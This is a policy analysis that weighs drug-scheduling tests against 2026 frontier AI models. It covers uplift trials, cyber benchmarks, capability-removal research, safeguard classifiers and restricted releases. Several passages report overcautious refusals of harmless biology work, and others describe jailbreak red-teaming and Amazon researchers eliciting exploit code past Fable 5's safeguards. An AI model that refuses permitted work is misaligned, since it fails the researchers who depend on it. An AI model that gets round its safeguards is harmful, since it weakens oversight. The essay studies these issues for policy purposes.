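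Even so, Anthropic treats several of its models, including the later Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR notes this in an outside review of Mythos 5.1 and asks the company for larger human trials and independent risk assessments. Anthropic has in effect made the first Schedule I finding against its own models. This is a precautionary judgement based on many kinds of test, and the published trials do not prove it. A regulator might also have to make a precautionary judgement, because a model could be obsolete before a conclusive trial was finished.

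### Compared with what?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used an early version of Beam to plan the reconstruction of a virus and ten used Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial does not support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model and so there was no baseline for measuring how much either one helped. At most it could show that Beam helps more than Kimi K3, and even that would be hard to show with 20 people and one extreme result.

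The developer's comparison with Kimi K3 is defensible for another purpose, deciding whether to withhold Beam. If attackers can already use Kimi K3, keeping Beam off the market achieves little unless Beam is better. Amazon used ordinary internet search as its baseline, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. The same model could therefore show large uplift over 2023 tools and none over Kimi K3.

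The reworded first finding doesn't settle which baseline to use, since it depends on what people could do with "the other tools available to them". Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent compared with the best model already on sale. No model would look very dangerous next to its predecessor, but after ten releases the chance of success would be about six times what it was at the start. A fixed baseline such as 2023 would reveal that increase, but it could lead officials to bar a model whose equal anyone could download. Congress would do better to ask for both comparisons. The one with a fixed date would show how dangerous the technology has become, and the one with current rivals would show whether barring the model would help.

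Even a large uplift would not multiply the risk of a disaster by the same amount, because an attacker also needs a motive, money, materials and luck. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. That is an opinion, and the forecasters' record gives some reason for caution. Before learning the original trial's results, they expected 27 percent of the people with models to complete the core tasks.

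### Mythos and software flaws

Cyber capability is easier to test, because a program that breaks into a copy of a real system would probably work on the original. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly over this capability, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in June.

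The review separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored nearly perfectly.

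The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Epoch examined the records of 21 organisations and found that the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

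Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage for defenders is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This seems to be partly because it can write an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real. If so, the skill with the highest misuse potential also helps make the model useful to security teams. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers. If the second finding counts only uses that need the dangerous capability, a few statements like Mozilla's are better evidence than any number of chatbot conversations about everyday topics like cooking.

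Officials could probably make the first finding for Mythos Preview on this record, at least if "high" means well above other models of the time. But benchmarks measure the model's abilities and, unlike the biology trials, don't show what a person can do with the model. Early users told Axios that such models needed skilled people to direct them and check their work (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). The model may therefore help novices less than the benchmarks suggest, and professionals more. Nobody has published a trial of Mythos Preview in which novices and professionals attack test systems with and without it.

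The finding would not have stayed true for long either. A model seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026 will be level with it by about November if the trend holds, and the trend has been getting steeper. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the test compared models with their contemporaries, officials would have to reconsider Mythos Preview within the year. If it used a fixed standard, most new frontier models would soon meet it.

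### What people use chatbots for

Usage records show much more ordinary uses. The largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. An automated system sorted a sample of 1.5 million conversations by topic so that the researchers could count them without reading them. Practical guidance made up about 29 percent of messages, seeking information 24 percent and writing 24 percent, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Tutoring, which the study counts as practical guidance, made up roughly 10 percent of all messages, and computer programming made up 4.2 percent.

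Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a somewhat different mix of users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts personal use at about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Conversations most often produced explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). About a sixth produced code or other technical work. These figures exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's separate tool for programmers, so they understate the share of Claude's use that is programming.

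The shares also vary with the time of year. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations between two editions of Anthropic's index, and the *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes part of the drop to student holidays. An agency that sampled a single week in January could badly underestimate a model's use in education.

Records like these could show the widespread experience that the health department's test requires, but they are weak evidence that a use works. The fact that a tenth of messages are about tutoring shows that people want tutoring, and perhaps that they think the model is good at it, but it doesn't show that they learn more as a result.

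The drug categories are also hard to borrow because the same use of an AI model could count as evidence of abuse or as an accepted use, depending on how Congress adapted the terms. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT use in the study was unrelated to work, up from 53 percent about a year earlier. One of the four traditional signs of a drug's potential for abuse is that people take it on their own initiative and not on a doctor's advice. If Congress copied that sign into an AI law and replaced "doctor's" with "professional", most of the recipes, travel plans and letters to landlords in the study would count as evidence of abuse. If it counted any lawful use as an accepted use, the same conversations would keep the model out of Schedule I.

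These studies also cannot show how much misuse there is. The ChatGPT sample excluded deleted conversations, people under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. Excluding banned accounts makes sense in a study of economic value, but it removes many of the people who matter most in a study of misuse. Even with a complete sample, sorting conversations by topic would put a fraudulent letter from a fake law firm under writing.

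### What the bans show

The main public evidence about actual misuse comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. In February 2026 OpenAI described bans on romance scammers, on influence operations and on users with ties to law enforcement in China. One of the operations had tried to smear Japan's prime minister, the first woman to hold that office (Insurance Journal, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). One network, based in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. It used both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

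OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members used ChatGPT for much routine office work. They asked it to polish their internal work reports, pull usernames out of text and format data for spreadsheets. They also asked for code to manage accounts on several social media platforms. None of these tasks requires the kind of dangerous capability examined in the biology trials, and software much older than ChatGPT could have done some of them.

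The scams do real harm, but in each case AI probably adds only modestly to what the scammers could do without it. Romance scams existed long before chatbots, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that scammers typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and sometimes other companies' models. This combination also makes it hard to tell how much of the harm any one model caused. Drug agencies face a similar problem when emergency patients have taken several drugs, although blood tests can help identify which ones.

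These reports describe only cases that OpenAI caught and chose to include, so they do not give a rate of misuse. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection, and a careful attacker may never appear in the reports. For an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, there may be no record. Officials who relied on ban reports would learn most about the companies that look hardest for misuse and publish what they find, and might penalise those companies for doing so.

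### Why counting users misleads

DEA relies on total users and total harm. Applied to AI, that approach would rank ChatGPT far above a specialised model used by a few dozen people in misuse potential, because ChatGPT would have the most scams simply by having the most users. It had 700 million weekly users in the period that OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes.

Dividing by the number of users, as the health department did in 2023, corrects that mistake for drugs. Emergency visits are common and usually involve the person who took the drug, so the rate helps users estimate their own risk. But it is a poor measure of rare harms to third parties. Suppose two services run the same model, one with a million users and the other with a hundred million, and each has one user who is trying to start an epidemic. The second service's 99 million additional users make its rate of dangerous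 users a hundred times lower, but the public faces the same danger from each service.

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that disasters are rare. If disasters strike independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e<sup>−λ</sup>, or about 5 percent when λ = 3. One year without a disaster therefore rules out, at the usual 95 percent level, only an average of more than three a year, and ten such years rule out only an average above 0.3. The number of users does not appear in the calculation. Hundreds of millions of harmless conversations can show that most people are harmless, but they are very little evidence of whether a disaster will happen once in twenty years or once in a thousand.

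A better estimate of the yearly harm would multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of serious attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Uplift trials help estimate the second quantity, though usually for one stage of the work and with volunteers who are not attackers. Ban reports give a partial view of the first, the number of attempts, mostly for fraud and propaganda. For biological attacks, the number of attempts is the least certain of the three quantities, and it could rise if the task becomes easier. An AI agency would probably have to get that number from police and intelligence services, much as DEA relies on police reports about drugs.

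Access rules also distort the record. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so few people had the chance to misuse it, and a short list of incidents would reflect the restriction as much as the model. DEA once counted a restricted drug's lack of use against it. An AI agency could make the reverse mistake by restricting a model, seeing no misuse, and lifting the restriction because the model's misuse potential seemed low.

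## Experiments in removing a dangerous capability and keeping the rest

One accepted use keeps a whole model out of Schedule I. This rule would matter much less if developers could remove the dangerous skill, because officials could then classify the versions with and without it separately, as drug law does with different formulations of THC. The objection to the test therefore depends on whether a model's useful skills can be separated from its dangerous ones. Several research groups have tested this since 2025, mostly in biology.

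Many of these experiments measure danger with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker or hacker would need but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. For ordinary skills, they use exams such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. A perfect removal would cut the WMDP score to 25 percent and leave the MMLU score unchanged. But WMDP is a rough measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on its biology questions. For one test, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

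### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to delete dangerous text before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. They removed every document containing at least two of these terms from their training data, about 8 percent of the documents. In a milder version, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checked the documents removed from the last phase of training and put back those it classified as harmless. The team trained some models on the filtered data and others on the original data, all with 6.9 billion parameters.

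The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous questions when they had to rate each answer separately. The removal was less complete when they saw the options side by side. The researchers saw no loss in skills outside biology, such as common sense, reading and the 53 unrelated MMLU subjects. But the unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so there was less knowledge to remove than in a frontier model.

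The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WMDP score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The paper describes this as a 33 percent reduction, fairly counting only the part of the score above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. But a model that scores 33.7 percent knows very little about weapons, so the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that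 scores 80 percent. Stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also found that dangerous text is hard to identify. Their most accurate classifier on sample documents written by a model was a large model following written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

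Filtering out single words and word fragments does less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, and keep biology. Their largest word-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Whole-document filtering removed less of the skill, leaving a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

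Medicine and biology overlap heavily, so this result is the best evidence that a developer can remove one capability and keep a closely related one. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models, although a model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by comparison.

Filtering the training data of specialised biology models gives a similar result, with an important exception. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and were tested on how well they predicted the effects of mutations. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent of the improvement that normally comes with greater size, compared with 36 percent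 on viral proteins.

The filtered models got better at predicting viral mutations without training on viral proteins, presumably because viral and other proteins follow some of the same rules. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. An official who looked only at the average could think the filter had removed the models' skill with a particular virus when that skill was largely intact.

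Companies already filter training data, but outsiders can't easily check how well. OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several such statements and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

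### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A filtered model is no use to a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge, and training a second frontier model for the laboratory would be extremely expensive. Some researchers have therefore tried to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the network, which the developer can keep for approved users and delete for everyone else.

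Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model that they trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer. The method has three steps:

1. When the training text is about biology, only the reserved weights change.
2. When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
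3. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The finished model was worse at biology than one trained with a strict filter, which had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. But it retained more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Its general knowledge was about the same as that of an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less computing power.

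*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. An 800-million-parameter model was given separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an unusual programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions from one training run. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and had little effect on the model's other abilities. The gap between having a module on and having it off widened with model size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

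Modules also work better than filtering when labels are wrong or missing, which matters because nobody can label all the text on the internet correctly. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training. The modular model predicted it only as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent. That is a clear advantage, but a model that predicts virology text at that level still knows much of the subject.

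Both teams measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models could do anything dangerous. Anthropic, which collaborated on the modular method, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model on the market and may never do so.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) modified three existing open-weight models instead of training new ones from scratch. Each model is divided into many small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer, trained the model to send hazardous text to them, and then deleted them. They followed this with a light round of unlearning, a technique for removing knowledge from a finished model, to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

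In Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters, the score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8 percent, so the developer could offer a public version and a restricted one. Jin and colleagues emphasise that the two versions' MMLU scores differ by less than 3 points, but the public version scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model.

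Most of that loss was in subjects close to the targeted knowledge. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the decline. Scores on the other subjects fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points. After such a removal, Mentor, the hypothetical tutor with knowledge of viruses, would probably still teach algebra well, but schools might notice a difference in its biology lessons.

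The method worked less well on another of the models, Intern-S2. Deleting the new experts lowered its biology score only from 79 to 64 percent. The unlearning round lowered it to 30 percent, so much of the hazardous knowledge had stayed outside the removable part. The restricted version also performed worse at this stage, scoring 62 percent against the original model's 83, though it recovered most of the loss in the final stage of training.

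### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it when tests reveal a danger after training. Jin and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods with their own. The table shows the results for two of the nine on Qwen3.5. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on hazardous text. RMU disrupts the model's internal processing of that text and is designed to leave the rest of its processing unchanged.

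| Qwen3.5 | WMDP score | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology: original model** | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Removable experts | 32.4% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| **Cybersecurity: original model** | 57.6% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Removable experts | 28.2% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| RMU | 27.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7% | 74.4% | 0% |

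Gradient ascent removed all the hazardous biology knowledge, but only by wrecking the model. When used to remove cybersecurity knowledge, it left the model with most of its score on MMLU, a general exam, but unable to do any school mathematics. An agency that checked accepted uses with one general exam could therefore approve a version that was useless for many of them.

RMU did much better, removing about two-thirds of the biology score above guessing without lowering the MMLU score. The removable experts took out 87 percent but did some damage. Which method is better depends on how dangerous the third left by RMU is.

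O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique called circuit breaking, which also disrupts the processing of harmful text. It did about as well as filtering on their basic tests. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, but circuit breaking largely prevented this. The two methods worked best together.

People who have a model's weights can undo some removals, and some last much longer than others. Restoring knowledge that unlearning has suppressed tends to be easier than teaching a model something it never knew. Jin and colleagues found that their removable experts held up better than any of the unlearning methods they tested, but not perfectly. Even filtering the training data is not permanent, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable in protein models.

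### Screening requests

A hosted model can keep its dangerous knowledge if safeguards reliably stop the wrong people from using it. Anthropic uses classifiers that monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the second increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

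*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes each answer. If the activity looks suspicious, a second classifier examines the whole exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block it. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detector passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

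An overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or 1 query in 2,000, is very low, but the rate for biology queries could be much higher, because nearly all queries come from people who never ask about the subject. Suppose that 1 query in 200 concerns advanced biology and that every refusal falls on one of them. The system would then refuse 10 percent of advanced biology queries. A lesser problem is that Anthropic presents the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which may include some that deserved refusal.

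Specialist work supports this concern. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

These refusals may have come from the models' own training and not from a separate classifier, so they don't measure Cunningham's system. They do show that models can differ widely in how much harmless work they refuse. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxins, but Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences. A biologist would find one of these models usable and the other frustrating, and a national average would hide that difference.

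Some mistakes are hard to avoid. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear weapons flagged conversations about current events, which a later check recognised as harmless by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A developer can reduce the effect of a mistake by passing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. The weaker model's answer may be good enough for a recipe or a history essay, but not for a researcher who needs the stronger model's knowledge of viruses.

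### Biology and software security

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is probably precise knowledge of this kind. Most chatbot users never need to know how a particular virus behaves in a laboratory, and a developer can identify many of the papers that contain those details.

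Finding flaws in software is much closer to a general skill. A model with a good understanding of code could notice that a program never checks who is asking for a customer's records, even if the model's training included no text about hacking. The discovery would help a thief as much as the program's owner. To remove the skill, a developer would have to make the model worse at understanding code, and programming is one of the main professional uses of these models.

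Writing exploits might be easier to separate, but Mythos Preview's value to security teams seems to depend partly on that skill too.

The results from Qwen3.5 do not contradict this argument, even though removing cybersecurity with the new experts lowered the MMLU score by only 1.7 points, compared with 5.2 for biology. WMDP's cybersecurity questions test what a model knows about attacks, not whether it can find a flaw in a program it has never seen, and none of the general tests that Jin and colleagues used involved writing or repairing software. The experiment shows that a model can lose facts about hacking while keeping most of its knowledge of history or law.

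Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module has the same limitation. They trained it on security research papers but left ordinary code in the main training data. Deleting the module would leave the model's knowledge of code largely intact, and probably much of its ability to find flaws in code.

Other results from Jin and colleagues do hint that cybersecurity is harder to separate from general skills than biology is. They counted an unlearning method as having collapsed if the model fell below half its original score on any of four general tests. Across nine methods and three models, this happened in 10 of 27 attempts to remove biology and 15 of 27 attempts to remove cybersecurity. On another model, Gemma 4, their own method lowered the school mathematics score by 18 points when removing cybersecurity and 5 points when removing biology, though the finished model regained most of the loss.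 This evidence is suggestive at best, because they had less cybersecurity text to train with, which could explain some of the difference.

A better experiment would start with a model that is good at finding flaws, apply one of these methods, and then separately measure how well the model finds flaws, writes exploits and repairs ordinary bugs. If only its exploit writing got worse, a developer could sell programmers a version that carries much less risk. None of the experiments did this, so the claim that the skills are inseparable rests mainly on the argument about how people find flaws. That argument is strong enough that a law should not assume a safe version is available.

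These experiments separate virology from algebra and, to a lesser extent, from the rest of biology, but not the virology that helps an attacker from the virology that helps a vaccine designer. A vaccine designer may need the predictions that Maiwald and colleagues' filter made worse. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible by any method where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. A public version could therefore serve teachers and programmers, but virologists would still need the full model.

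### When officials could classify a version

The share of dangerous knowledge that a method removes is a poor basis for classification, because the finding on misuse potential concerns the danger that remains. Removing 87 percent of the dangerous knowledge may make a weak model harmless but leave a much stronger one able to give an attacker serious help. Officials should test the public version as if it were a new model and ask how much uplift it gives over the tools already available. A WMDP score near 25 percent would be a good sign, but a trial with people, like the one Active Site ran with novices, would be better evidence. The model should have its search tools connected during the trial, since a filtered model can use dangerous information that it finds.

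The model must also remain useful for its accepted uses. A loss of one or two points on an exam would probably not matter. But if the cleaned version of Mentor is a noticeably worse biology tutor, biology teachers have good reason to ask for something better, and officials might approve a third version that keeps school biology and omits advanced virology. Modules would, at least in principle, make this extra version affordable. For screening, the relevant figure is the rate of wrongful refusals among the professionals affected, which developers would have to measure separately from general traffic.

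How long the removal must last depends on whether the developer hosts the model or releases its weights. If the model is hosted, officials could treat it and its classifiers as one version and test it again whenever the developer changes either part. With open weights, an outside classifier offers no protection, and no method described here reliably survives a determined effort to reverse it. Officials should assume that an open-weight version still has the skill its developer removed, unless outside experts have tried to recover that skill and failed. Even then, better methods might recover it.

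By these standards, a hosted general-purpose model without advanced virology knowledge could plausibly be classified separately today from the full version, which would be reserved for vetted laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which everyone uses the same filtered model and only trusted users can connect it to a library of the missing knowledge.

Software security has no comparable version to classify, so the developer must decide who may ask the model to look for flaws, which programs they may ask about and what they may do with the results.

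## The restricted AI releases of 2026 and the question of supervised safety

In 2026 two AI companies and the US government had to decide who could use models that were unusually good at breaking into software. The third Schedule I finding is a lack of accepted safety under qualified supervision, and their decisions are the closest anyone has come to applying it to AI. DEA rarely considers this finding separately from accepted use, but nobody seriously doubted that the models were useful, so the companies and officials had to judge safety on its own.

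### April: Anthropic restricts its own model

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company still had to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. For example, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

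Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company was by then admitting about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements.

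As with a Schedule II drug, only approved handlers could have the model. But the manufacturer wrote the rules and chose the handlers, whereas a company that makes an opioid does not decide which doctors may prescribe it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

### The executive order of June 2

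President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and may voluntarily work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

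The order therefore had something like the first Schedule I finding, high potential for abuse, but only for hacking. A model that could help a novice grow a virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The designation does not consider accepted use. However, the same order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so its drafters plainly expected the most dangerous models to have accepted uses.

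### Fable 5 and the export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and only the Project Glasswing partners could use it. The release resembled split scheduling in drug law, with Fable 5 at roughly the level of Schedule V and Mythos 5 at the level of Schedule II.

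Anthropic justified the public release by saying that its safeguards were now strong enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and had not found one. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

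Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order relied on export controls, which also cover "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

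Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order cited national security but gave no specific details. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. This account comes from an interested party, but the government has not published a competing one.

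Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. It wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed an export licence for either model (letter quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

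As written, the June 12 order restricted access by nationality, which no drug schedule does, but its effect was close to that of an emergency Schedule I order. Customers could not use either model, while researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. Unlike DEA's emergency orders, the June 12 order took effect immediately. All customers lost access partly because Anthropic did not know who they were; if it had, American customers could have kept their access.

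On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of vetted US organisations. Four days later, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, the safer version, for everyone. That sequence makes sense only if safety depends on who is using the model as well as on what the model can do.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, on security grounds. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a preview for organisations that the government had approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at about 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered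 release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials approved customers case by case and that their criteria were unclear.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places the strongest version of the model below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI objected to making this restricted-access process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days at the equivalent of Schedule II before its general release. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared that release for July 9 after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives.

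### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 4 officials showed it to more than ten companies at the White House, but had no plans to publish it. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the threshold for a covered model is also secret, and that five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its criteria. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right has since asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

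There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for who gets access. In US drug regulation, for example, anyone can look up fentanyl's schedule and what a hospital must do to stock it.

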